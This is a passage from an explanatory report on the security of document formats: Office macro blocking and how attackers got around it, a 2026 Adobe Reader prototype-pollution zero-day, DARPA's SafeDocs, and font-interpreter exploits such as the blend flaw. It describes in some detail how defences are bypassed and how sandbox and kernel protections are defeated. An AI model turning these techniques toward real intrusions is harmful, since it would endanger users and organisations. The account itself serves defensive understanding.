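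The security company ReversingLabs saw a surge of malicious examples in late November 2020. SensorsTechForum reported that the company found almost 160,000 Excel documents with these macros, nearly all of them malicious or suspicious. The proportion among all Excel documents with these macros was likely lower, because a security company's collection probably contains few ordinary corporate spreadsheets. Even so, the figure suggests that criminals had become major users of a nearly forgotten feature.

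In early 2021 Microsoft extended AMSI to Excel 4.0 macros. Excel now records what a macro does and pauses before a dangerous step, such as starting a program, to pass the record to the antivirus software. By then the macro has decoded itself, so the disguise no longer helps. Later that year Microsoft began to turn Excel 4.0 macros off by default, a change that first reached ordinary subscribers in October.

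### The 2022 default block

In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would also block VBA macros in files from the internet. Office recognises these files by a label called the Mark of the Web. The label is a small hidden record, named Zone.Identifier, that Windows normally attaches when a browser downloads a file or a user saves an email attachment. It contains a number for the file's origin, where 3 means the internet and 4 means a restricted site.

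Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* gives the order in which Office decides what to do with a labelled file:

1. If the file is in a folder that the user or administrator has designated as trusted, Office runs the macros.
2. If the macros have a digital signature from a publisher the computer trusts, Office runs them.
3. If an administrator has set a policy for macros, Office follows it.
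4. If the user clicked "Enable Content" for this file before the change, Office runs the macros.
5. Otherwise Office blocks them.

The user then sees a red "Security Risk" banner with a "Learn More" button but no button to run the macros. Someone determined to run them can close the document, open the file's properties in Windows and tick "Unblock", which removes the label. This takes more effort than clicking a button inside the document and is harder to do by reflex.

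The block depends on where a file came from, not on what its macros do. Office therefore avoids the hard problem of judging a program, but the defence can fail if a file lacks the label that records its origin. Windows can store the label only on disks that use its NTFS file system, so a file copied to a memory stick in the older FAT32 format loses it. Files that Microsoft's OneDrive synchronises to a computer don't receive it. Microsoft also warns that if an organisation marks its SharePoint site as trusted, anyone who can add files there can get macros past the block.

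Microsoft released the change to preview users on 12 April 2022 and withdrew it in early July, with little explanation at first. According to Sophos, Microsoft announced on 20 July that it was resuming the release after reviewing customer feedback. Most subscribers began to receive the block on 27 July, and businesses on the slowest update schedule got it in January 2023.

### How attackers responded

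*How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World*, by the security company Proofpoint, reports that the use of attachments with VBA or Excel 4.0 macros fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022 in the email campaigns the company examined. Over the same period, the number of campaigns using container files or Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175%, and the number using shortcuts rose by 1,675%.

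These percentages come from small counts. Computer Weekly reports just under 70 campaigns with VBA macros in October 2021 and just over 21 in June 2022. Shortcut campaigns rose by 1,675%, to almost eighteen times their earlier number, which suggests there were very few to begin with. A single large group could also change the totals. Use of Excel 4.0 macros jumped in March 2022, probably because of the criminals who distributed the malware Emotet.

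A container is a file that holds other files, such as a ZIP or RAR archive or an ISO disk image. When a user downloaded one, Windows labelled the container but not necessarily the document inside. An ISO image, for example, opens like a disc, with a file system that cannot store the label. Office treated an unlabelled document as a local file and showed the old "Enable Content" button. The security firm Outflank demonstrated this weakness in 2020, according to Cybersecurity Dive, two years before Microsoft made the label the basis of its main defence against macros.

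Attackers could also replace the document in the container with another kind of file that can run commands. A Windows shortcut, or LNK file, stores a command that Windows runs when someone double-clicks it, and an attacker can give it a PDF icon. At least ten groups that Proofpoint tracked began using shortcuts after February 2022.

Proofpoint's figures end in June 2022, before most users had the VBA block, although they are often cited as showing its effect. The block on Excel 4.0 macros was already in place for many users and may explain part of the fall. Proofpoint attributes the rest to the announcements, which is plausible because a criminal group that depends on macros has good reason to test a replacement before they stop working. The figures also count campaigns, not infected computers, so they cannot show whether the harm fell or only shifted to other methods of attack.

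Later evidence suggests that the block did make attackers' work harder. Proofpoint found that after macros no single technique became reliable enough for everyone to adopt, and that groups kept experimenting with file types and methods. Proofpoint (2023) described Emotet's distributors as slow to adapt, although they sent over 25 million messages in 2022. But once a leading group found something that worked, others copied it within weeks or months. The block probably caused the most difficulty for groups without the time or skill to develop new methods. It took away an easy attack that had worked for years, but Windows still had many other ways to run a command from a file.

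### Macros in 2025 and 2026

Microsoft has continued to restrict active content in Office. In January 2022, it had already disabled Dynamic Data Exchange in Excel, an old feature that exchanged data with other programs and could also start them. It extended the macro block to Publisher in February 2023 and to Project in August 2024. The block still applies only to Office on Windows.

Espionage groups still use macro documents as phishing lures. TechRadar's *Iranian MuddyWater hackers use compromised mailboxes for global phishing scams* says these lures "practically died" in 2022, but that is roughly true only of ordinary crime. In August 2025, MuddyWater, an Iranian state group, sent engineers at a company in the United Arab Emirates a Word document with a blurred picture meant to make them click "Enable Content". Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, recorded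 another attempt on the same company in January 2026, this time with an Excel file for its finance staff. That month, ThaiCERT's *MuddyWater Uses RustyWater RAT in Spear-Phishing Campaign Targeting Middle Eastern Organizations* (2026) described a similar Word attack on diplomats, banks and shipping firms.

Russia's APT28 kept revising its macro documents until at least January 2026, according to the research group Lab52. One version displayed a fake Word error to make the victim think the file was damaged.

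Office does not offer "Enable Content" when the default block applies, so MuddyWater presumably relies on a missing label, an old version of Office or a permissive setting. A spy trying to get into one particular company can make several attempts, but a criminal group sending tens of thousands of messages needs a method that works on an ordinary, up-to-date computer.

Attackers still use containers and shortcuts for that reason. Rogue Authority's *One VHDX kit, five lures* (2026) examines a kit, in use since at least September 2026, that puts a virtual disk inside a ZIP archive. The disk contains a shortcut disguised as a PDF. When the victim opens the shortcut, a real PDF appears while a hidden program contacts a server to get the next code to run. ChatGPT had written two of the decoy PDFs, which still carried signed labels from OpenAI recording this.

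Other attackers ask the victim to run the command. In ClickFix, a web page displays a fake error or security check and tells the visitor to paste a command into Windows to get past it. SANS noted that TA584, a prominent criminal group that sells access to hacked organisations, adopted ClickFix in 2025. In November 2026, *Fake PharmaCare PDF sent from genuine provider accounts delivers remote-access malware* described an attack in which a link to a supposed PDF led to a fake verification step that got people to install malware. Like "Enable Content", these tricks rely on people approving a program they don't understand, but Office's restrictions don't apply to them.

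Office files remain common in attacks. *Каждый четвертый вредоносный файл в корпоративных сетях — документ Word или Excel* (Antipov, 2026) reported in September 2026 that one in four malicious files found in corporate networks was a Word or Excel document. That count is not limited to files with macros, and some attackers now use bugs in Office instead. In late January 2026 Microsoft issued an emergency fix for one such bug, CVE-2026-21509. The hacking group APT28 exploited the bug in Word documents sent to government agencies across Europe, and *APT28 Hackers Exploit Newly Patched Microsoft Office Vulnerability* (ThaiCERT, 2026) reports that one of those documents dated from the day after the bug became public.

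## PDF: a page format with JavaScript inside

Adobe released the Portable Document Format in 1993 so that a document would look the same on any screen or printer. It developed PDF from PostScript, its Turing-complete language for describing pages to printers. PDF's designers kept PostScript's drawing commands but left out features such as loops. This was a good start by LangSec's principle of minimal power, but Adobe made the format much more powerful over the following years.

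### How programs got into pages

Businesses wanted PDFs that people could fill in as well as print. A tax form that adds up its own columns needs a program, so Adobe added form fields in 1996 and JavaScript a few years later. According to Adobe's *JavaScript Contexts in Acrobat*, an author can attach a script to a document, a page or a field, and the script runs in response to events such as opening the document or clicking a button.

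Other features also had ordinary purposes. Embedded files let someone attach the spreadsheet a report was based on, and launch actions let a click in one document open another file or start a program. Multimedia, 3D models and Flash came later. Adobe's *Application Security Overview* now advises administrators to review the settings for nearly all of these features.

PDF also lets an author store each image in a compression format that suits it, so a viewer needs decoders for several formats. The FORCEDENTRY attack exploited the decoder for one of them, JBIG2. A viewer also needs code to handle fonts, and attackers have used PDFs to exploit flaws in that code too.

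### Objects, streams and the table at the end

A PDF consists mostly of numbered objects. An object can be something simple, such as a number or a piece of text, or a dictionary, which pairs names with values. Objects refer to each other by number, so the object for a page might point to object 12 for its font.

A PDF stores bulky data in a stream, which is a dictionary followed by a run of bytes. The dictionary gives the length of the data and lists the filters needed to decode it. A stream can use several filters, so a viewer may have to convert text into bytes, decompress the bytes, and pass the result to an image decoder. Since 2003 the format has also allowed a compressed stream to contain other objects. A scanner that searches the raw file for the word "JavaScript" can therefore miss a script that the viewer will run.

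A viewer finds the objects by using a cross-reference table, which lists each object's position in the file. The viewer starts at the end of the file, where it reads the table's position. It then finds the root object, called the catalog, and follows references to the pages, forms and scripts. This makes editing fast, because a program can add a changed page and a new table to the end of the file without touching the rest, and viewers will use the new version.

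A PDF records some facts twice. The cross-reference table gives each object's position, and the object itself also carries a label. A stream has both a recorded length and a marker at its end. If the two records disagree, a strict parser would reject the file. Many viewers instead search the whole file for anything that looks like an object and rebuild the table. Two viewers that do this differently can show different documents from the same file, a discrepancy called a parser differential.

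Even a careful programmer would struggle to get all of this right. The PDF standard is about 1,000 pages of English and depends on more than 70 other documents, according to DARPA (2023), the US military's research agency. *A SafeDocs update* (Wyatt, 2020) described corrections to missing and contradictory statements in the standard about basic syntax, including a mistake over where curly braces could separate one item from the next. A PDF's version number is also an unreliable guide for a parser. In 2024 the PDF Association, the industry's umbrella body, reported that 20% of existing files used features newer than their stated version.

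Most PDF software follows unofficial rules, which DARPA describes as accepting the malformed files that other permissive software already accepts. This leniency follows Postel's rule and is hard to reverse, because a user whose old file no longer opens will probably blame the viewer. Researchers have used the resulting confusion to make forged signatures look valid and to hide malicious content from scanners.

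### Adobe's defences before 2026

Adobe's oldest defence was to divide its JavaScript functions into ordinary and privileged ones. An ordinary function might add up the fields on a form, while a privileged one might read a file from the disk. Adobe's *Privileged versus non-privileged context* says privileged functions work only in certain situations, such as when Acrobat starts up or someone types a command into its console. A script that runs because a user opened a page cannot normally call them.

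This was too strict for some of Adobe's own features, so version 7 introduced trusted functions, which can use privileged operations even when an ordinary script calls them. Only code that is already privileged can create a trusted function, and Acrobat Users' *Using trusted functions* explains that the programmer must also mark the lines that need the extra privileges. The scheme works only if every trusted function safely handles the data it receives from untrusted documents.

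Adobe patched flaws as people found them, and in 2009 it added a way to block individual JavaScript functions. According to Adobe's *JavaScript Controls*, a patch could put a vulnerable function on a blocklist until a fix was ready. If a document used a blocked function, Reader also refused to run the document's other scripts. This let Adobe respond quickly, but only to known flaws.

About 28% of known software exploits in the first quarter of 2010 targeted Adobe Reader, according to McAfee figures reported by Krebs on Security (2010). In July, Adobe announced a sandbox for Reader called Protected Mode. It released the sandbox with Reader X in November (Stevens, *Quickpost*, 2010).

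To do something the sandbox forbids, such as saving a file, Reader sends a request to a separate program called a broker, which checks it against a list of permitted actions. An attacker who takes over Reader must also attack the broker or get a harmful request past its checks.

Adobe had to keep Reader useful, so the list included some risky items. Computer Weekly's *Sandboxing for secure app development* says the broker could open attachments in other programs and start a helper for shared reviews, in which several people comment on one PDF. The first version restricted only writing, so malicious code inside Reader could still read the user's files. SecurityWeek reported that Adobe restricted reading as well in Reader XI. That version also had a much stricter mode called Protected View, but an Adobe reference sheet shows it was off by default.

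Researchers kept finding ways around the limits on scripts. Unit 42's *Palo Alto Networks Discovers Two Adobe Reader Privileged JavaScript Zero-Days* described a bypass that Adobe patched in October 2016. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Adobe Acrobat Reader DC Object Prototype Pollution API Restrictions Bypass* (2023) described another, from the hacking contest Pwn2Own. That bypass used a technique called prototype pollution, as did the attackers whose PDFs became known in 2026.

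### The 2026 zero-day

On 26 March 2026 someone uploaded a PDF to EXPMON, a public system that opens suspicious files in real programs and records what happens. EXPMON flagged the file as possibly suspicious and recommended manual review, but its creator, Haifei Li, was busy with another project and did not examine it until early April. Li published an analysis on 7 April (EXPMON, 2026). The attack worked against the latest version of Reader, and the victim only had to open the PDF.

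The file had been uploaded on 23 March to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with dozens of scanners. Only five of 64 scanners flagged it. The day after Li's post, another researcher found a related file uploaded on 28 November 2025. When N3mes1s (2026) examined both files in *Adobe Reader Zero-Day PDF Exploit*, six of 77 scanners detected one and seven detected the other. A day later the counts were nine and eleven, so some companies had evidently added detection after the publicity.

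The attackers hid their main program in a PDF form field with no width or height. The file's obvious script was short and written almost entirely in punctuation. It fetched nearly 100,000 characters of encoded text from the field, decoded them, and ran the result as JavaScript. A scanner that examined only the places where PDFs normally keep scripts would have missed the main program.

SECUINFRA's *Adobe Reader 0-day Exploit* gives a small example of how easily tools can read the same PDF differently. Two slashes in the encoded text appeared as "#2F", which could cause errors when an analyst tried to decode it. SECUINFRA suspected a parser anomaly or a deliberate trick, but "#2F" may just be PDF's normal way of writing a slash inside a name, which a viewer would convert back to a slash.

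### How the script gained privileges

JavaScript objects can share properties through a common parent, called a prototype. If a program looks up a property that an object lacks, JavaScript checks the prototype. In prototype pollution, an attacker adds a property to the prototype that nearly every object in the program shares, so those objects appear to have it too.

STAR Labs' *Three Bugs Walk Into a PDF* (2026) compared Adobe's code before and after the patches to find where this mattered. The central mistake was in a trusted function that logged users in to a document-sharing service. The function stored its connection to the service in a variable that the programmer had forgotten to declare, so JavaScript looked for the variable among the program's global properties and then in the shared prototype, where the attackers had put a fake connection. Using the fake connection set off a series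 of calls that ended with Reader registering the attackers' function as trusted.

The attackers exploited two more mistakes in Adobe's code to get that far. One was in the code for alert boxes, which built a small script for each button by pasting in the button's name, so any JavaScript in the name ran as part of the script. The other was in the code for sharing files, which didn't check that a document's path was text. The attackers supplied an object instead, and Adobe's code called the login function when it tried to search the object as text.

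The attack did not corrupt memory, so rewriting Reader in a memory-safe language would not have prevented it. A parser that checked the PDF's syntax perfectly would probably have accepted the file. Pasting a button's name into a script is an injection flaw, a kind that Poll thought LangSec researchers had neglected. Reader was vulnerable to it only because PDFs can contain scripts.

Adobe fixed the login function on 11 April by changing one line to declare the variable. Adobe (2026) confirmed that attackers had exploited this flaw, CVE-2026-34621. On 14 April, Adobe released another update, in which STAR Labs found fixes for the alert boxes and for the text assumption, which affected eight functions. In the bulletin for that update, Adobe (2026) said it knew of no attacks using the two flaws it listed. STAR Labs found that the attackers' file used all three mistakes, but it was not certain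 that the fixes in the second update exactly matched Adobe's two CVE numbers.

### What the sandbox stopped

Once it had privileges, the script collected the computer's language, the Reader version and the PDF's location. It also read a system file to work out the exact version of Windows. It sent these details to the attackers' server through a Reader function meant for subscribing to news feeds. The server could reply with more JavaScript for Reader to run.

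Li never received a reply. N3mes1s found that the server sent automated test systems an empty script, which suggests the attackers wanted to choose their victims before revealing anything valuable. To see what was possible, Li changed the PDF to contact a different server. Reader ran the script this server returned and also sent the server an image from a Windows system folder.

The sandbox limited the damage because the script could read only files that the restricted Reader process could read. Li expected that taking full control of the computer would require further exploits, including one to escape the sandbox. Nobody has published such an exploit from this campaign, so it is unclear whether the attackers had one. Adobe lists the flaw's possible impact as arbitrary code execution, but the public demonstrations ran only privileged JavaScript, which is serious but gives an attacker less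 control.

A spy may only need to read files. An Adobe security overview says that Protected Mode stops attackers from "accessing and extracting sensitive data", but this attack did both without escaping the sandbox. The sandbox had to let Reader open some files and let Reader's features use the network. A script that controls those features can use the same permissions, and the broker has no obvious way to tell the script's requests from legitimate ones.

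Both known PDFs displayed Russian text, one about disruption to gas supplies. According to Help Net Security's *Acrobat Reader zero-day exploited in the wild for many months (CVE-2026-34621)*, this points to Russian-speaking targets in government, energy or infrastructure. It is hard to say more with only two samples and no named victims. Most criminals don't need such an elaborate attack. Security Point Break's *Adobe Reader Bug Found in 2025 Patched After Exploitation* cites HP figures showing that PDFs made up 11% of the threats one HP product stopped in late 2025. The recent campaigns HP described relied on tricks such as fake Adobe update pages.

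The same article describes a memory error in Reader's JavaScript engine that the security company Exodus Intelligence found in February 2025 and Adobe patched in April 2026. Reader could free an object's memory but keep a pointer to it. Exodus showed that a malicious PDF could use this error to run code in the 32-bit version of Reader. Attackers can thus either misuse the functions that JavaScript offers or attack the engine that runs it.

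Adobe is still finding both kinds of flaw. In September 2026, it fixed 32 more in Acrobat and Reader and knew of no attacks using them (Adobe, 2026). Most were memory errors, and 18 could lead to arbitrary code execution. One was another prototype pollution flaw that let a document read files.

### SafeDocs and the search for a smaller PDF

DARPA had already tried a more fundamental approach with SafeDocs, a research programme started in 2018, based on LangSec and managed by Sergey Bratus, who had helped to found the field. Under the plan in DARPA's *Safe Documents*, researchers would work out the rules that real files follow, including the common violations, and then find a simpler subset that programs could check reliably. They would also build tools to generate parsers from a precise description of a format.

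PDF was the main test case. The PDF Association wrote the Arlington PDF Model, a description of the format that both people and programs can read. In *SafeDocs’ latest research into securing PDF*, Wyatt (2021) counted 514 kinds of object and more than 5,000 rules in the model. Writing the rules down exposed errors in the PDF standard. By June 2023, researchers had proposed 117 corrections, and the international standards body had approved 88 of them. Some of the corrections changed the standard to match what software already did.

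The programme also produced parser generators such as DaeDaLus, which creates memory-safe parsers, and tools for comparing how different programs read the same file. DARPA's *SafeDocuments (SafeDocs) Program* (2025) also lists a tool for analysing Python's pickle files, because AI researchers use them widely.

Adoption has been patchy. The organisation behind the colour profiles used in PDFs and images accepted all the changes SafeDocs recommended. The US National Archives uses an improved tool for extracting text from PDFs, and one company used the Arlington model to improve its PDF-creation software. But DARPA's examples do not include a major viewer that replaced its parser with a generated one. The programme ended in 2023, and the PDF Association (2023) expected its full benefits to take years to appear.

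A safe subset of PDF has proved harder to deliver than better tools. When DARPA's program began, the PDF Association described such a subset as a potential outcome, but the main achievements that DARPA announced in 2023 did not include a standard one. PDF/A, a 2005 standard for archives, is a partial precedent because it bans JavaScript. But it allows JBIG2 images and requires embedded fonts, so software that opens PDF/A files still needs some of the most dangerous decoders.

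Existing files are the larger difficulty. Adobe says people open more than 400 billion PDFs a year. If a strict viewer refused 1% of those, it would fail four billion times, mostly on harmless documents. Wyatt observed that a specification cannot settle how software should handle real files while meeting customers' expectations. A hospital or court with decades of slightly broken PDFs still needs to open them. It could use a tolerant program in a strong sandbox to convert old files to a simpler form, and open only the converted copies elsewhere, but the copies would lose any features that the simpler form left out.

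Turning off JavaScript is an easier step any user can take now, though some forms then stop working. The Stack's *Adobe Reader 0day abused in wild to deliver three-stage exploit chain* recommended it as a first response to the 2026 attack. Reader can show a yellow bar that lets the user trust the document once or always, so an attacker can try to persuade the user to click it, as the writers of malicious macros did with "Enable Content".

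## Fonts: small programs that draw letters

Early personal computers used bitmap fonts, in which each letter was a fixed grid of dots that suited only one size. In 1984 Adobe introduced fonts that instead store each letter as an outline of lines and curves, which a computer can scale to any size and fill in. Apple released a rival outline format, TrueType, in 1991 and licensed it to Microsoft for free. Fonts in both formats contain programs, but the programs do different jobs in each.

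### Hinting and charstrings

TrueType's programs, written in a Turing-complete bytecode language, keep small text legible. Suppose the two upright strokes of an "h" are each 1.4 pixels wide. If the screen can fill only whole pixels, one stroke may come out one pixel wide and the other two, depending on where each falls on the grid. A font designer can prevent this with bytecode that aligns points of the outline with the pixels, a technique called hinting.

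Perry notes in *Swift at Apple* that text on high-resolution screens looks good without hinting, but Apple still supports fonts that need it. The interpreter also has to process fonts from untrusted sources, because people have been able to embed TrueType fonts in PDFs since 1994 and in web pages since 2008.

Adobe's Type 1 fonts use programs for the drawing itself. The shape of each character is a charstring, a short program in a cut-down form of PostScript. OpenType, which Microsoft and Adobe developed later, can contain charstrings too. The charstring interpreter is a stack machine, like the one that reads Python's pickle files. It keeps numbers in a pile called the operand stack, and instructions take their inputs from the pile. Five items are enough to draw a line:

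| Item in the charstring | Operand stack afterwards | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | Adds a number to the stack |
| 4 | 60, 4 | Adds another |
| add | 64 | Replaces the two numbers with their sum |
| 0 | 64, 0 | Adds another number |
| rlineto | empty | Draws a line 64 units to the right and 0 up |

Jurczyk (2015), a researcher at Google's Project Zero, draws a square by giving one drawing instruction eight numbers: 64, 0, 0, 64, −64, 0, 0 and −64. The pen moves right, up, left and down.

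Charstrings can do arithmetic and choose between two values, but they have no loops or jumps. By LangSec's principle of minimal power, this is a better design than TrueType's. The simpler design still gave Windows users little protection, because the interpreters for both languages had memory errors.

### Fonts in the Windows kernel

The kernel is the core of an operating system, and code that runs there can control the whole computer. Early versions of Windows NT kept most graphics code outside the kernel, in an ordinary process that programs had to go through to draw something. With Windows NT 4.0, Microsoft moved the graphics code into the kernel. Microsoft's *MS Windows NT Kernel-mode User and GDI White Paper* lists faster graphics, lower memory use and a simpler design as the reasons.

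Moving the graphics code into the kernel cut the time needed to reach it from at least 70 microseconds to four or five on a 90 MHz Pentium, according to techshelps' *Performance and Memory*. PowerPoint ran 15 to 20% faster.

Microsoft's TrueType interpreter was part of this code. From Windows 2000, Windows also included an Adobe kernel driver that ran charstrings. A font in a document or web page could thus run its program through an interpreter in the most privileged part of the system. A bug in either interpreter could let an attacker take over the computer at once, even if the program that opened the document ran in a sandbox.

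In 2011 the Hungarian laboratory CrySyS found a Word document that used an embedded font to install Duqu, malware that many researchers attributed to the makers of the earlier Stuxnet worm. CERT/CC's *Microsoft Windows TrueType font parsing vulnerability* (2011) explains that a font embedded in a document or web page could run the attacker's code in the kernel. Teblin's *Anatomy of Duqu exploit* (2012) showed that the font's own bytecode was part of the attack.

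eWeek's *Duqu exploited zero day vulnerability in Microsoft Windows kernel* reports that the attackers worded the document for one particular organisation. The document installed Duqu only during an eight-day period, according to IT Pro's *Microsoft Windows vulnerability exploited by Duqu*. GCVE's *CVE-2011-3402* records that the US government added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in October 2025.

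### The "blend" flaw

In early 2015 Jurczyk reviewed Adobe's charstring interpreter in Windows by hand. The worst flaw was in an instruction called "blend", and Jurczyk's *One font vulnerability to rule them all* traces its history.

In 1991 Adobe introduced Multiple Master fonts, which could hold different versions of each letter, such as a light and a heavy one, and let software mix them to get any weight in between. Adobe documented the blend instruction, which did the mixing, in 1998. Hardly anyone made such fonts, and Adobe removed blend from the specification in 2000. Fifteen years later, the interpreter in Windows still supported it, along with every other feature the format had ever had.

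Blend takes a count, *n*, from the operand stack. In a font with *k* master designs, blend then removes *k* × *n* numbers and puts back *n* mixed ones, so the stack gets shorter by *n* × (*k* − 1). With two designs and a count of 3, for example, it removes six numbers and puts back three.

Adobe's programmers had written several checks for this instruction, which confirmed that the stack held enough numbers to remove and had enough room for the results. But the programmers forgot that the count could be negative. A negative count requires no numbers and no room, so it passed the checks. The interpreter then shortened the stack by a negative amount, which made it longer. With two designs and a count of −100, the interpreter moved its stack pointer, which marks the top of the stack, up by 100 places, although the operand stack had only 48.

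The interpreter kept the operand stack inside the program's own stack, the region of memory where a program stores working data and the addresses it will return to. After a bad blend, the pointer could point to where those addresses were stored, and the interpreter still continued to the next instruction.

Instructions that make the stack longer, such as the one that puts a number on it, then failed because they checked the upper limit first. Instructions that shorten the stack or leave its length unchanged had no such check, because the programmers assumed that the pointer could never be past the limit. Jurczyk found eleven that could still write to the stack, including add, subtract, multiply and exchange. With these and a separate storage area that charstrings can use, a font could copy a value from the program's real stack, do arithmetic on it, and write a value of the attacker's choice.

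This was enough to get past the standard protections in Windows 8.1. Windows put a secret value before each return address to catch overflows that write straight through memory, but the font could jump over it. Windows also loaded code at random addresses, but the font could read a real address from the stack and calculate the others it needed. Because Windows would not run data as code, the font first had to chain together fragments of existing code.

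Blend is an unusually clear example of a weird machine. In Dullien's terms, a pointer outside the operand stack is a weird state, and the instructions that still work are the weird machine's instruction set. Attackers usually have to work out that set for themselves, but Adobe had published documentation for these instructions.

The interpreter also let attackers get around random addresses. An attacker finishes the file before the victim's computer chooses its addresses, so with a passive file the attacker can only guess them. A font can look up the addresses and calculate with them, which is why Jurczyk's attack on Reader worked every time. In 2011, a developer known as comex had used a similar attack to remove Apple's restrictions from iPhones. Jurczyk, writing as j00ru, describes how that attack let a font carry out PostScript operations inside one of the font library's internal structures.

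### One mistake in two programs

Adobe had used the same interpreter code in Reader, so Jurczyk could build one PDF that exploited the same mistake twice. The font first took control of Reader, whose sandbox still restricted it. Because even a sandboxed program has to draw text, the attack could then send a font to the kernel, where the blend exploit worked again, this time without a sandbox. The flaw is listed as CVE-2015-3052 in Reader and CVE-2015-0093 in Windows.

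Only 32-bit Windows had the kernel flaw. In the 64-bit version, one of the checks happened to treat the count as a number that could not be negative, so −100 became a huge number and the check rejected it. On 64-bit Windows, Jurczyk escaped the sandbox with a different bug, also in code left over from Multiple Masters. The interpreter had a table with three entries, numbered 0 to 2, but a faulty comparison also allowed entry 3.

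A table on Jurczyk's blog lists eight charstring flaws from this research. All eight affected the Windows kernel, five also affected Reader, and one also affected two other Microsoft font libraries. Jurczyk's PDF was a demonstration, and Microsoft and Adobe had patched the flaws before its details came out.

### What fuzzing found

Project Zero next fuzzed the rest of the font code in Windows and found 16 flaws in the kernel between May 2015 and early 2016. Two of them had already been used by others, one in an exploit leaked from Hacking Team, a company that sold surveillance software, and the other in an attack at the hacking contest Pwn2Own.

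Both flaws were easy to find. In Hacking Team's, the driver reserved memory for the number of items given in the file but always copied the first one, so a count of zero caused an overflow. The Pwn2Own flaw was in a TrueType instruction called IUP, which adjusts the points that a font's other instructions have left alone. Under the specification, using IUP on one group of points is an error, but Windows did not check for it. Jurczyk could trigger the flaw with many ordinary fonts by changing a single bit in each.

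After about a year, the team's methods found no more bugs in the kernel. This was good evidence that no easily found bugs remained, but weaker evidence about other bugs, and at least one simple flaw survived until 2020. Adobe's driver caught many of its own memory errors and kept running, which hid them from a fuzzer that relied on crashes to detect bugs.

### Moving fonts out of the kernel

In Windows 10, Microsoft moved font handling to a separate process with restricted permissions. Jurczyk had called for this kind of change after the blend research, since it limits the damage from bugs nobody has found yet.

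In 2020 attackers exploited a flaw in another Multiple Master feature, a list of positions for the master designs. The code had room for 16 entries but didn't limit how many it read, so a longer list overwrote the program's stack. Adobe had fixed the same mistake in its own copy of the code several years earlier, but the Windows copy still had it.

On Windows 8.1 and earlier, the attackers combined this flaw with a second font bug to run code in the kernel. They did not exploit the flaw on Windows 10, although it was still present. According to CERT/CC, code that exploited it there would have run in a sandbox with limited privileges. CERT-EU's *Remote-Code-Execution Vulnerabilities in All Versions of Windows* notes that an attacker would have needed another vulnerability to escape the sandbox.

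Jurczyk (2021) concluded that this part of Windows had "lost its value for sandbox escapes" and expected few further attacks on it. This conclusion applies only to escaping a sandbox through Windows fonts, but attackers can also use fonts to get into a program.

Attackers exploited flaws in font handling in 2023. *CVE-2023-26369* (Lecigne) describes a flaw in how Adobe Reader handled bitmaps inside TrueType fonts. Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023), in *Operation Triangulation*, analysed an attack on iPhones, including those of researchers at their own company, Kaspersky. The zero-click attack began with a message attachment that exploited a flaw in ADJUST, an undocumented TrueType instruction that had been in Apple's interpreter since the early 1990s. *Researching Triangulation detecting CVE-2023-41990 with single byte signatures* (msuiche) reports that leaked source code indicates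 the instruction was originally for Japanese characters. The attackers used two more zero-days to take full control of the phone. Apple fixed the font flaw by removing the instruction.

### Checking web fonts before use

Chrome and Firefox pass each downloaded font through the OpenType Sanitiser before any other font code reads it. The sanitiser strictly checks the font's tables and allows only a fixed list of charstring instructions, which is enough for 99.9% of valid fonts. This is close to what LangSec researchers recommend, which is to use a smaller language and check the input fully before using it.

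A charstring has a storage area of 32 numbers, which the "get" instruction reads. In one of the 2015 flaws, several interpreters did not clear this area first, so a font could read whatever another part of the program had left there. Jurczyk wrote a font that drew the leftover data as a grid of 1,024 squares, one for each bit, with a filled square for a 1. A script on a web page could then read the pixels and recover the data.

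On Windows, Chrome, Firefox and Internet Explorer all used a Microsoft library with this flaw, but only Internet Explorer was vulnerable. The sanitiser protected the other two by rejecting fonts containing "get". It accepted only instructions on an approved list; a list of known dangers would have missed the attack, because the sanitiser's developers did not know about the leak. They had left "get" off the approved list because they could not verify which storage position it would read and knew of no legitimate font that used it.

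The sanitiser protects browsers from malicious web fonts, but it doesn't check fonts that arrive in a Word document or in a message to a phone. Browsers still had to run the font instructions that the sanitiser allowed.

### Rewriting the interpreters

On Android, ChromeOS and Linux, Chrome long relied on FreeType, an open-source font library written in C. Google had fuzzed FreeType since 2012, and Chrome also used the sanitiser and a sandbox. *Memory safety for web fonts* (Röttsches, Sheeter and Brokaw, 2025) reports that font flaws still repeatedly reached users, and that keeping up with the fuzzer's findings took at least a quarter of one engineer's time.

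Fonts are hard to fuzz well because their tables depend on one another. A random change usually produces a file that the library rejects before it reaches the deeper code. One serious flaw in colour fonts took more than ten months to find.

Google replaced FreeType with Skrifa, a library written in Rust, and by March 2025 Chrome was using it on all three systems, according to OSnews' *Memory safety for web fonts in Chrome*. The switch covered web fonts first, with the operating systems' own fonts to follow. Skrifa still includes a hinting interpreter, but Rust stops a program that tries to reach outside an array. By March 2025, nine months of fuzzing had found 39 bugs in Skrifa, none of them critical to security. Some made fonts display incorrectly or caused a controlled crash.

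Apple rewrote its TrueType interpreter in Swift, another memory-safe language, for its autumn 2025 releases. Engineers wanted every letter to look exactly as it had before, so they compared the old and new interpreters on 27 million character shapes from fonts in 4,200 PDFs. They had chosen these PDFs to exercise the same code as the full set of 10 million. Perry says nobody had reported a bug in the new interpreter. It was also 13% faster on average, which matters because Microsoft had put font code in the kernel for speed.

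Rewriting a font interpreter in a memory-safe language such as Rust or Swift would not prevent every attack, because the interpreter would still run whatever program the font contains. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) shows that ordinary hinting instructions can measure activity in the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. A font could use these measurements to help identify which website a person was visiting or which page of a PDF was on the screen.

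### FreeType in 2025 and 2026

Many other programs still use FreeType, and researchers keep finding flaws in it. Several involve variable fonts, a modern relative of Multiple Masters in which one file covers a range of weights or widths. stack.watch's *Freetype Freetype* lists CVE-2025-27363, from March 2025, an arithmetic error that made the library reserve too little memory and write past the end of it. A year later, Coopersmith's *Announcing FreeType 2.14.2, fixes CVE-2026-23865* (2026) relayed a report of an integer overflow in the same area that could cause an out-of-bounds read. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-23865* rates the flaw as moderate. In July, Ubuntu's *USN-8562-1* (2026) described another variable-font flaw, which could crash the library or reveal information.

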